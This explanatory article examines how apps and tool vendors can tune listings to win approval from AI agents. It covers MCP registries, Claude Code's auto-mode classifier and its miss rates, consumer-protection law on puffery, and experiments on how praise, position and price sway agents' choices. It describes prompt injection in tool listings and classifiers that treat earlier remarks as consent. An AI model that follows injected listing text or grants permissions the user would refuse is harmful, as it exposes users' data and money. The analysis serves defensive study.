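# How third-party apps could learn to word requests that AI agents approve

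## Agents that answer requests for people

AI agents increasingly decide for their users which software tool to call, which product to buy, and whether an outside app may read data or take an action. An agent that accepts or refuses requests on a user's behalf, or picks among offers, is a *gatekeeper agent*. The app, tool vendor or seller seeking its approval is the *requester*. Requesters write much of the text that these agents use to decide, so they can benefit from finding the wording, timing and branding that win approval. A *tuned request* is one in which the requester has changed only the presentation, not what it offers or asks for. The practice resembles older tricks that websites use to climb search rankings and that advertisers use to get past ad review.

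### From request to decision

Suppose a woman asks the AI assistant on her laptop to book a three-day trip to Lisbon in March. The assistant picks one of three travel apps and sends it the destination and month. The app asks for her calendar before it will suggest any flights, saying this is to avoid clashes with her meetings. The assistant can already read the calendar because she connected it weeks ago. It could send the app all of March, only the days she has free, or nothing, or it could ask her first.

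Her assistant is an agent as defined in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling another company's service. It would probably connect to the travel app through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call outside tools. MCP's maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, and their first example is an agent accessing a user's Google Calendar. To make its service available to agents, a company runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits had quadrupled within the year to more than 400 million by July 2026.

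To find the travel app, the assistant needs a *registry*, a directory or store of tools. MCP's maintainers opened an official one in September 2025 and described its contents as "self-reported information" from the people who run the servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers do check who owns a name, by requiring a publisher to prove control of the web domain or GitHub account that appears in it (*The MCP Registry*). They leave code scanning to the sites that host the code, and ratings and curation to the marketplaces that build on the registry.

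Anthropic's directory for Claude held more than 950 servers in July 2026. Anthropic's *Connectors directory* page separates "verified" entries, which the company has reviewed, from "community" entries, which have passed only its automated checks. Claude can suggest either kind during a chat when it seems relevant, and Anthropic ranks entries by usage. An agent's approval is therefore probably worth more to the travel company than one booking, because it also helps the app's ranking.

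Most of what the agent reads about the app is its *listing*, the name, description and other text that a requester writes for agents. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool has a name, a schema for its inputs and usually a plain-language description. It may also have annotations, which are hints about its behaviour. Agent software fetches all this from the server so that the language model can consider it alongside the user's message. The specification requires the software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The agent may read more text after it calls the tool, because the server can reply that it needs further input before it can finish. A request for a calendar could take this form.

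So the assistant decides on the calendar request based on the woman's message about Lisbon, perhaps a label from the registry, and a lot of text written by the travel company. It can't tell from that text whether the app really uses calendars to avoid clashes, or what else happens to them.

The user might get to decide herself. The specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the design of any prompt to whoever builds the agent. In the Claude apps, Anthropic can show the user a choice between "Allow once" and "Always allow". If she chooses "Always allow", the app stops asking about that tool until she changes the setting.

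The Lisbon trip involves three decisions that recur wherever agents answer for people. The assistant *chose a tool* when it picked this travel app over its rivals, a decision much like choosing a product in a shop. Now that the app has asked for her calendar, the assistant has to decide whether to *release data*. If the app later offers to add the flights to that calendar or charge her card, the assistant will have to decide whether to give it *permission to act*.

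Some mistakes in these decisions are harder for her to undo than others. A poor choice of app means a more expensive flight, which she may notice and can avoid next time. She can delete an unwanted calendar entry, but she may not get back a non-refundable fare. Sharing data is worse, because once her March calendar is on the travel company's server, she can't get it back by changing her settings. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells developers in its *Plugin guidelines* to request only the minimum that a task needs and to leave out broad fields collected "just in case". By that standard, a travel app designed to avoid clashes has a reason to request her free days but little reason to request the titles of her meetings.

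### Two ways to be wrong

A *false approval* is a yes to a request that the user, fully informed, would have refused. A *false refusal* is a no to a request that the user, fully informed, would have accepted. The definitions specify a fully informed user because a user who clicks yes without reading can make a false approval too.

An example with invented numbers shows why reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests. With full information, its user would accept 950 and refuse 50. The agent can't tell which are which, so it can only sort them by how suspicious they look.

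| How suspicious the request looks | User would accept | User would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 855 | 5 |
| Medium | 76 | 15 |
| High | 19 | 30 |

A strict agent approves only low-suspicion requests, and makes 5 false approvals and 95 false refusals. A lenient agent also approves medium-suspicion requests, which cuts false refusals to 19 but raises false approvals to 20. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because some acceptable requests look as suspicious as some unacceptable ones. To reduce both, the agent needs evidence that better distinguishes acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

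Wording can make the evidence less reliable. If the companies behind 10 of the 15 bad requests in the medium row reword them to look harmless, the strict agent's false approvals rise from 5 to 15, even though it hasn't relaxed its rule. Honest requesters also have a motive to reword their requests, since the agent refuses 95 acceptable ones.

The same trade-off appears in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. In "auto mode", a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the classifier's two stages. A fast first filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6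 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsidered the actions the filter had flagged, which reduced wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

The engineers used 10,000 real actions to measure how often the classifier blocked something it should have allowed, but only 52 to measure how often it allowed something it should have blocked. The 17 percent miss rate is therefore rough, since it represents about nine actions. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged consent. It took something the user had said earlier as permission for an action that the remark didn't cover. The woman's assistant could make the same mistake if it read "book me a trip" as permission to hand over a month of appointments.

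How strict approval should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Claude Code, wrongly blocking an action usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route, while wrongly approving one can delete work that nobody can restore.

### Why people hand the decision over

People who work with agents all day have tried to answer every request themselves, but there are too many. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that developers using Claude Code have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

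More experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic found that newcomers let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, which suggests that they had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That works tolerably for code, since a developer can reverse many of the changes, but less well for calendar data, which a user can't take back once the agent has shared it.

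Auto mode also speeds up work. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

People may not give up much protection when they let agents answer permission requests for them. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, users of Claude Code approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate is weak evidence by itself, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. But when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39 percent of them, which suggests that people do push back when a request is big enough to be worth reading.

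The company then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

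The check stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that the check had let through. Together, they would have caught 943, hardly more than the check alone. Testers also became less vigilant during a session, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless. The comparison also counts only false approvals, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with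 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a study by outside researchers, tested the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above the 17 percent that Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits never reach the check.

Even if we discount it heavily, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is fair evidence that routine clicking protects people very little. It is weaker evidence about the travel app, because the planted commands were plainly dangerous and nobody had worded them to persuade. The app's request for calendar access looks reasonable, and the company that wants the access chooses the wording.

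Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and on 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. Many people will therefore delegate these decisions without having chosen to. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against relying on it for sensitive operations.

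ChatGPT decides when to call a tool from the names and descriptions that developers supply. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises developers to treat that text "like product copy" and to use testing and analytics. In *Can app metadata and tool descriptions improve how ChatGPT discovers tools*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer called ManuelDario asked how to get an app discovered "without making metadata look like keyword stuffing". Both the advice and the question are legitimate, since a useful tool helps nobody if agents never find it. But the travel company once had to persuade a busy person to approve its request, and now an agent decides. The company can try again the next day with different wording, and could learn which wording gets approved.

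## Where clear description ends and manipulation begins

A travel company that rewords its calendar request may be fixing a clumsy sentence or hiding a bad deal. Either edit can produce a tuned request, because the term describes what the company changed and why, regardless of whether it treated anyone unfairly.

A request is tuned when its presentation has changed but what the app offers and asks for has not, and the requester made or kept the change because it raises approval. Presentation includes the wording, name, branding and timing.

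An app's offer is what the app does, not what its listing promises. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Docs to Descriptions* that an agent choosing a tool never sees the tool's code. If a vendor promises a new feature without writing any new code, the offer hasn't changed, and the listing is a tuned request with a false claim in it. If the vendor builds the feature and then announces it, the offer has changed, so the new listing isn't a tuned request.

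### Five edits to one weather tool

A hypothetical tool forecasts temperature and rain for European towns up to seven days ahead. It updates its forecasts every six hours, but its listing contains only the words "Weather data". The vendor wants more agents to choose the tool and is considering five edits to the listing.

| Kind of edit | New text | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer true description | "Forecasts temperature and rain for European towns, up to seven days ahead." | None should; running the tool confirms the text |
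| Praise | "A wonderful weather tool." | Delete the phrase and see whether agents choose differently |
| Misleading but literally true framing | "Updated every hour." (The server resends its data hourly, but the forecast usually hasn't changed.) | Work out what a reader would conclude, then test that conclusion |
| False claim | "Forecasts up to 30 days ahead." | Ask the tool for day eight |
| Prompt injection | A sentence ordering the agent to disregard other weather tools | Search the listing for orders about anything except how to use this tool |

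Praise is sales language that makes no checkable claim, so running the tool can't disprove it. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) sorts it into four kinds: superlatives, claims of popularity, claims of expert approval, and promises of happy users. Wang used a script to confirm that the test phrases contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. Claims of popularity and expert approval are borderline, since someone could count a tool's users or ask the experts, and a vendor that calls its tool popular when hardly anyone uses it has made a false claim.

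Prompt injection is text that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction, so whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on the agent. The sentence about disregarding other weather tools has no effect if the agent reads it only as the vendor's text. Honest listings also contain instructions, such as how to write a date or which questions the tool can answer, so a filter that flagged every command would flag many harmless listings. A better filter would have to separate instructions for using the tool from attempts to control how the agent treats competing tools.

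### Honest clarity also changes which tool wins

Many vendors could improve their listings without exaggerating. Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public sources in March 2025, before the official registry opened. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the servers' descriptions with their code and sort the defects into 18 categories.

The most common defect, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name shared with other tools, often a generic one such as "read_file". In 3,449 cases the description gave the wrong meaning for an input, and in 3,093 it didn't explain what the tool would return. Descriptions left out behaviour that the code had in 931 cases and side effects in another 773, while 572 described behaviour that the code didn't have. These counts rest on a language model's judgement, but if they are roughly right, an agent can wrongly approve a request without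 any persuasion, because the description leaves out what the tool does.

To test whether better descriptions would get a server chosen more often, the researchers assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, such as managing calendars or files. In each group they rewrote one listing to correct its errors, explain its inputs and results, and remove clutter, and left the other four unchanged. They then gave GPT-4o-mini 1,000 user queries and recorded which server it picked. It chose the rewritten one 72 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The figure was 78 percent for the briefest queries and 68 percent for the most detailed.

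The true gain is uncertain because the 20 percent is the rate expected from random choice, not the rate at which agents chose those servers before the rewrite. The experiment also used a single small model. In addition, the rewrites did more than describe the tools, because the researchers' standard for a good listing includes saying when an agent should prioritise the tool over others. A separate experiment varied one quality at a time. The quality that combines this advice with a plain statement of the tool's function had the largest effect, 11.6 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for accuracy. Some of the rewritten servers' success may therefore have come from telling the model when to choose them.

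### The line OpenAI draws

OpenAI would accept only part of that standard. Developers who publish plugins, its term for the packages in the ChatGPT Directory, must explain when to use each tool but may not try to influence the model to choose it over another plugin's tools. A description can say "Use for forecasts in Europe" but not "prefer this to other weather tools". Developers also can't recommend "overly broad triggering", which would presumably rule out telling the model to use a weather tool whenever someone mentions a holiday.

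Under the guidelines' "Fair play" clause, developers may not use text that the model reads, including titles, descriptions and tool annotations, to manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins, or to "interfere with fair discovery". Tool names shouldn't contain promotional or comparative language, and OpenAI gives "best", "official" and "pick_me" as examples to avoid. A tool's description must match its actual behaviour and mention relevant limitations and side effects. For the plugin as a whole, developers may not compare their product with others, make unverifiable claims or advertise discounts.

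Under these rules, the weather vendor could publish the clearer description but not the 30-day claim or the order to disregard rivals. It also couldn't publish "a wonderful weather tool", because nobody can verify that. It is less clear whether the rules allow "Updated every hour". The server does send data every hour, so the text matches the tool's behaviour in a narrow sense, but a reviewer could perhaps reject it under the requirement that descriptions "accurately reflect the plugin's value".

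OpenAI doesn't let a vendor mention a competitor, even if the vendor can prove that its own forecasts are more accurate. This deprives the agent of some useful evidence, but it saves reviewers from judging every dispute over such comparisons. OpenAI's separate advice to write metadata "like product copy" fits awkwardly with these rules, because product copy often uses words like "best".

### Cases that strain the definition

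When the weather vendor replaces "Weather data" with the clear description, agents rightly choose its tool more often. The request is still tuned, since the vendor changed only the text and wanted more approvals. But the change is good because it prevents false refusals by agents that couldn't tell what the tool did. The clear description might draw some agents away from a better tool with a vague listing, but the remedy is to improve that listing.

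Changes in timing are harder to classify. Suppose a weather app used to request the user's location at sign-up and now waits until someone wants a local forecast. If it no longer collects the location of people who only look up other cities, it collects less data than before, so the change goes beyond presentation. If it still collects the same data from everyone but waits for a moment when refusal is inconvenient, it has tuned the request to get approval. This question should seldom arise in ChatGPT, because OpenAI tells developers to rely on the rough location that the system shares and never to have their tools request GPS coordinates or addresses.

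A familiar brand name can be real evidence. If the weather tool belongs to a national broadcaster, an agent can infer from the broadcaster's name that the vendor has a forecasting record and a reputation to lose. A registry can check that the name is genuine, which it can't do for "wonderful". Adding the name doesn't change the forecasts, however, so the renamed listing is a tuned request. The agent would be wrong to give the name too much weight, for example by trusting a new restaurant-booking tool because the broadcaster's forecasts are good. OpenAI discourages generic plugin names that aren't tied to a brand and forbids impersonation. It also advises against using "official" in tool names, even for a broadcaster that could use the word truthfully.

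Suppose the vendor has software generate fifty listings, tracks which one agents choose most often and keeps the winner, which says "Updated every hour". Nobody at the company meant to mislead, and perhaps nobody read the sentence. The listing is still a tuned request, because the vendor kept it for its effect on approval. An agent that picks the tool to get the freshest forecast is just as mistaken as if a copywriter had planned the wording.

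### Intent, falsity or harm

Whether that vendor has manipulated anyone depends on how manipulation is defined. The vendor is innocent if manipulation requires intent, and probably innocent if it requires a false statement, since its server does send data every hour. Only a definition based on harm to the user's choice would count against the vendor.

Intent matters most when someone has to assign blame. Most of the 3,449 wrong input descriptions were probably careless, and treating their developers as manipulators would be unjust. Intent sometimes leaves evidence. *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a note by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published by the OECD, describes a case against Amazon that the FTC brought as the enforcer of US consumer law. The FTC alleged that a prominent button offering free two-day shipping enrolled customers in a Prime subscription,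 and that an internal document described the tactic as "misdirection". Fifty automated rewordings would leave no such document, and a rule based on intent would also reward companies for not reading what their software writes.

A ban on false statements is much easier to apply. A vendor can tell before publishing whether it is breaking the rule, and a reviewer can check by running the tool. Neither has to guess at motives or predict how a particular agent will react, and honest vendors can still write persuasively. But the ban would not cover "Updated every hour", most praise, or the location request that arrives at an inconvenient moment.

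The argument for drawing the line at harm starts with the user. If her assistant shares her calendar when she would have refused, it makes little difference to her whether the app won approval with a lie, a half-truth or a flattering adjective. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a similar view of technology in general. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) concludes from recent enforcement that effects on consumers' decisions matter most, not the novelty of the technology.

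Harm alone is too broad a test for manipulation, though. If a vendor's clear, true listing draws agents away from a better but badly described tool, the vendor has made some users worse off by telling the truth. Vendors also can't predict how every agent will respond to a sentence.

Harm to the user's choice still seems the best test for an auditor, provided the edit worked by some means other than giving the agent better evidence. That condition excludes the honest vendor but still covers the one that found "Updated every hour" by accident. A registry has to decide what to publish before anyone has used the tool, so falsity is a more practical test there. Intent is most useful for deciding how severely to punish someone.

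### Puffery, deception and the reader who isn't a person

Consumer lawyers have long distinguished deception from *puffery*, exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. A café can advertise the best coffee in the world because no sensible customer takes that literally. The FTC's Deception Statement, which explains how the agency judges misleading claims, generally exempts such exaggeration. The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices also permits exaggerated statements that sellers don't mean literally.

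The FTC has applied the same three-part test of deception since 1984, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The test requires a representation, omission or practice, which must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and material to the consumer's decisions, but it doesn't require intent.

Claims with numbers are the easiest to judge. The company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53 percent accurate. According to the FTC's note to the OECD, the settlement bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. The case would have been much harder to bring if Workado had promised only "amazing" accuracy.

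"Updated every hour" would probably fall in between, because it implies that the forecast itself is fresh. In comments to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) points out that when the meaning of an implied claim isn't evident from the claim itself, the Deception Statement requires the agency to show with outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand it that way.

The tolerance for puffery rests on the assumption that readers discount it, but agents may not. In Wang's experiments, combining all four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models. The user can't discount the praise because she never sees it. It is also unclear whether a court should consider how the user would have understood the claim or how a reasonable agent would, and the answers might differ. Wang leaves it to legal scholars to decide whether the FTC's guidance on endorsements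 and search advertising covers descriptions written for agents.

Regulators have recently said more about AI systems that mislead people than about sellers that mislead AI systems. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological aims. Businesses also answer for the agents they use, which would matter to a vendor whose agent writes its listings. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan argues that US consumer-protection liability extends to what a company's autonomous agents do. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells British firms that they are as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

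The CMA comes closer to the weather vendor's case when it says that UK consumer law applies "whether decisions are made by people or by AI". Read broadly, that would cover a seller that misleads a shopper's assistant. But the CMA's worked examples are about businesses that deploy agents, and the regulator doesn't discuss claims that a seller writes for someone else's agent.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published as a proposal on 11 November, would replace the EU directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and carry over its rules on misleading conduct. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10(1) would also forbid traders to run online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. A vendor that fools an agent hasn't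 directly deceived a consumer, but it may well have distorted what the consumer buys. It is less clear that a listing fetched by software counts as an online interface.

The legal scholar Christoph Busch argued in 2025 that the Digital Fairness Act must regulate purchasing agents explicitly, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), published the day the proposal appeared, listed AI agents among the matters that still needed careful thought. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. If they accept the current text, the Commission could add to the list of banned interface designs without new legislation, and it might later use that power to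 address text aimed at agents.

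## How wording, position and brand move an agent's choice

The more strongly praise affects agents, the more it matters that the law tolerates it. By 2025 there were signs that wording affected agents a great deal. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (2025), Kazem Faghih and colleagues combined several kinds of edit to a tool's description, including assertive language, claims about maintenance and examples of use. According to Wang's summary, the models GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often. Presentation may not explain the whole increase, because some of the edits may have contained useful information. An example of use, for instance, can help an agent call a tool correctly.

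Wang's own experiments changed one ingredient at a time.

### Pairs of listings that differ in one way

Each trial gave a model a user's request and two tool listings, and the model had to call one of the tools. Wang assembled the listings from blocks of text. Both listings described the tool's function in the same words. One could also include praise or a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, and neutral filler kept the two listings about the same length. Every trial ran with the listings in both orders, so that a tendency to choose the first listing wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of praise.

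The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and the still smaller GPT-5.4-nano. Wang preregistered them, fixing the hypotheses, test texts and analysis before collecting data so that nobody could choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The preregistration is a dated entry in the project's own code repository, which is a somewhat weaker guarantee than an outside registry. Wang tested nano on 11 kinds of task, such as sending email and forecasting the weather, but could afford to test mini on only three in the praise experiment. Wang held back another three kinds of task until the analysis was final.

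Without praise, nano chose the listing under test 53 percent of the time and mini 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected between two equivalent tools. When that listing had all four kinds of praise, the shares rose to 96 and 90 percent. The table shows the effect of each addition in percentage points.

| Added to the listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
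| Claim of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Claim of expert approval | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of happy users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

Adding a superlative had nearly the same effect as specifying a finer forecast, even though only the finer forecast costs money. The specification did 3 points worse than a superlative in nano and less than half a point better in mini, both well within the margin of error.

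In earlier exploratory experiments, Wang added fabricated statistics and endorsements to listings that already contained praise, and the models picked those listings 2 percentage points less often on average. Most of the models were already choosing the praised listing almost every time, which left little room for an increase. Still, a registry that banned only false statements would probably leave much of the effect of sales language in place.

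Stacked praise also worked on the sealed tasks, raising picks by 35 points in nano and 31 in mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect there after Wang corrected for multiple tests, but the sealed set was too small to reliably detect effects below 16 to 26 points. The ranking of the four kinds is therefore less certain than the effect of combining them. Promises of happy users came last in the main experiments but second in the exploratory ones, perhaps because the earlier phrases included words about capability, such as "fastest". All the preregistered results are provisional until two raters check whether any of the praise contains a factual claim.

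In the exploratory experiments, all five models chose a listing full of sales language more often than a neutral one. The rate was about 95 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 92 for o4-mini, 82 for GPT-5.4-mini, 81 for nano and 68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures probably overstate the effect of pure praise, because the sales text was longer and mentioned capabilities, and Wang had picked tasks that showed large effects in earlier runs. Claude hardly reacted to any single kind of praise. When choosing among five tools, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the heavily promoted one in every trial. Claude picked it in 47 percent of trials, still more than double the 20 percent expected by chance.

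### When praise beats fitness for the job

When two tools are equivalent, an agent that picks the praised one does its user no harm. Wang tested whether praise could also cause false approvals by adding it to tools that couldn't do what the user wanted. When a tool didn't support the required region or language, praise never got nano or mini to choose it. For example, when asked for the weather in Nairobi, both passed over a praised tool that covered only the United States.

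Nano and mini were less reliable with numbers. When a tool's limit was too low for the task, stacked praise raised the share of runs in which nano picked that tool from 16 to 51 percent, and mini's share from 0 to 21 percent.

Suppose a user has a 300 MB file, and an agent must choose between a tool that accepts files up to 5 MB and one that accepts files up to 2 GB. Only the second tool can take the file, since 2 GB is about 2,000 MB. To choose correctly, the agent has to notice that size matters, convert the units and compare the results. If it compared only the numbers 5 and 2, it would choose the wrong tool. Nano chose the wrong tool in half the trials even without any praise, and in 80 percent when the wrong tool's listing included praise.

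Nano's results for all six tasks with numeric limits vary widely:

| What the task needs | Limit of wrong tool | Limit of right tool | Wrong picks, no praise | Wrong picks, stacked praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 web sources | 5 | 20 | 8% | 68% |
| A five-minute program run | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| A meeting of 40 people | 5 | 100 | 5% | 35% |
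| An email to 120 people | 3 | 500 | 0% | 20% |
| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 | 10 million | 3% | 13% |

Praise caused the most errors when the tools were hard to compare, either because their limits were in different units or because the wrong tool fell only slightly short. The meeting task doesn't fit this explanation well, since its limits are far apart and in the same unit, and Wang cautions that six tasks can't establish the cause. Praise misled Mini less. It picked the right tool for the 300 MB file every time, even when the wrong one was praised, but it chose the inadequate web search tool in 43 percent of trials with stacked praise.

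Wang separated numeric limits from regional ones only after seeing the data, so the contrast needs a new test. The sealed tasks support it for nano, where praise raised wrong picks on numeric limits from 5 to 31 percent, but mini made no mistakes there. Regional limits may not protect users of every model. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18 percent of trials, while DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini never did.

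Praise did little for tools that requested data they didn't need, adding at most about 3 points to their share. That is encouraging for people whose assistants can read their calendars, but the test was easy because the user, unlike the woman planning her trip to Lisbon, stated that no personal data was needed.

### Where the listing appears

When Wang gave two tools identical listings, nano and mini each picked the tool listed first about 86 percent of the time, a lead of 72 percentage points over the second.

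The user loses nothing when an agent breaks a tie this way, but the vendor in second place does. Nano's preference for a position disappeared when one of the tools didn't cover the right region, and praise could also overcome it. A praised listing in second place won 98 percent of nano's picks, compared with 76 percent for a plain listing in first place. In mini, the two did about equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite preference, choosing the first of two neutral listings only 21 percent of the time.

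Different shopping agents also favor different positions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight Amazon products of one type, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. An agent saw a screenshot of the page and had to buy one item for a customer with no stated preferences. For each type of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

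Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but each favoured different columns. The researchers used a standard choice model, in which a product's chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of its score. Their estimates imply that if all eight products were otherwise identical, the one at the top left would account for about 37 percent of GPT-4.1's purchases, three times an equal share of 12.5 percent. The product in that position would account for about 13 percent of Gemini's purchases and 11 percent of Claude's.

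These preferences can change with a model update. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Telling agents to ignore position made no significant difference. Strong position effects also remained when agents saw a plain list of product data instead of the web page, so the page layout wasn't the only cause.

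Other researchers have found much smaller position effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations, models recommended a hotel only 2 to 4 percentage points less often when it was lower on the list than when it came first. Most models were nearly neutral, but one, gemini-2.0-flash, gave first place an advantage of about 26 points. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), when agents and people chose independently from randomly ordered lists, most of the language models showed little position bias, and people showed more.

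The findings probably differ partly because the agents had different amounts of information to compare. Hotels differ in price and reputation, while two identical listings give an agent nothing to compare. The amount of reasoning may matter too. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Position affected the final choice mainly at the lower levels. Wang limited each reply to 64 tokens, a few dozen words at most, so nano and mini had almost no room to reason.

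Wadi and Ma also found that agents inspected lower-ranked listings less often, and those in the middle least of all, though rank affected agents less than it affects people. An agent can therefore pass over a listing without reading it in full. Position probably matters more than the hotel figures suggest when a vendor's calendar tool is one of many similar ones in a registry, because near-ties are common.

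### Prices, ratings and badges

In the mock shop, all three models preferred cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews, but they sometimes missed small advantages. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 bought a rival 28.7 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 15 percent of the time. Larger differences in rating led to far fewer mistakes.

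The models also tended to avoid products tagged "Sponsored" and to favour those tagged "Overall Pick". Many users would accept both habits, because "Sponsored" means a seller paid for the placement and "Overall Pick" is the shop's own endorsement. But the experiment assigned the tags at random, so they did not indicate which products were better.

Promotional tactics that work on people don't reliably work on AI agents. *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents* (Sabbah and Acar, Harvard Business Review, 2026) tested eight common promotional devices on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents much as they influence human buyers. Scarcity notices and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

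Agents can still be influenced. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 experiments and concluded that order, ratings, prices and psychological nudges strongly influenced the agents' choices. The researchers describe the agents as following simple, brittle rules of thumb. A seller who wants to exploit those rules has to find out what works on agents, and perhaps on each model separately.

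In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a persuasive sentence is worth in money. They showed models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, ratings and specifications. They added a sentence to one product's description, then raised that product's price in steps until the models chose it only half the time. The premium at that point measures the sentence's value.

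In six of the conditions, the models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal. The premiums in those conditions ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, a difference that a test counting only choices would have mostly missed. On a $100 pair of headphones, the weakest sentence would justify paying an extra $1.60 and the strongest an extra $21.40 for otherwise the same product.

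Part of such a premium may be reasonable, since a real bestseller's popularity is some evidence that it's good. But one of the largest premiums came from saying how many buyers kept the product instead of how many sent it back, even though both versions gave the agent the same information.

Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on seven main models, but several of these, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were old by October 2026. They also tested Jev, a system that outputs the probability of a choice instead of text. Most of the sentences had little effect on its output, but the strongest claims of popularity did change it.

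### Brand names

A familiar brand might also influence agents, but the shopping and tool experiments give only indirect evidence. When Allouah and colleagues offered eight fitness watches in shuffled positions, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the Fitbit Inspire 45 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each picked it about 25 percent. Random choice would give 12.5 percent. The well-known brand may explain the difference, but so may the watch's price, features or ratings.

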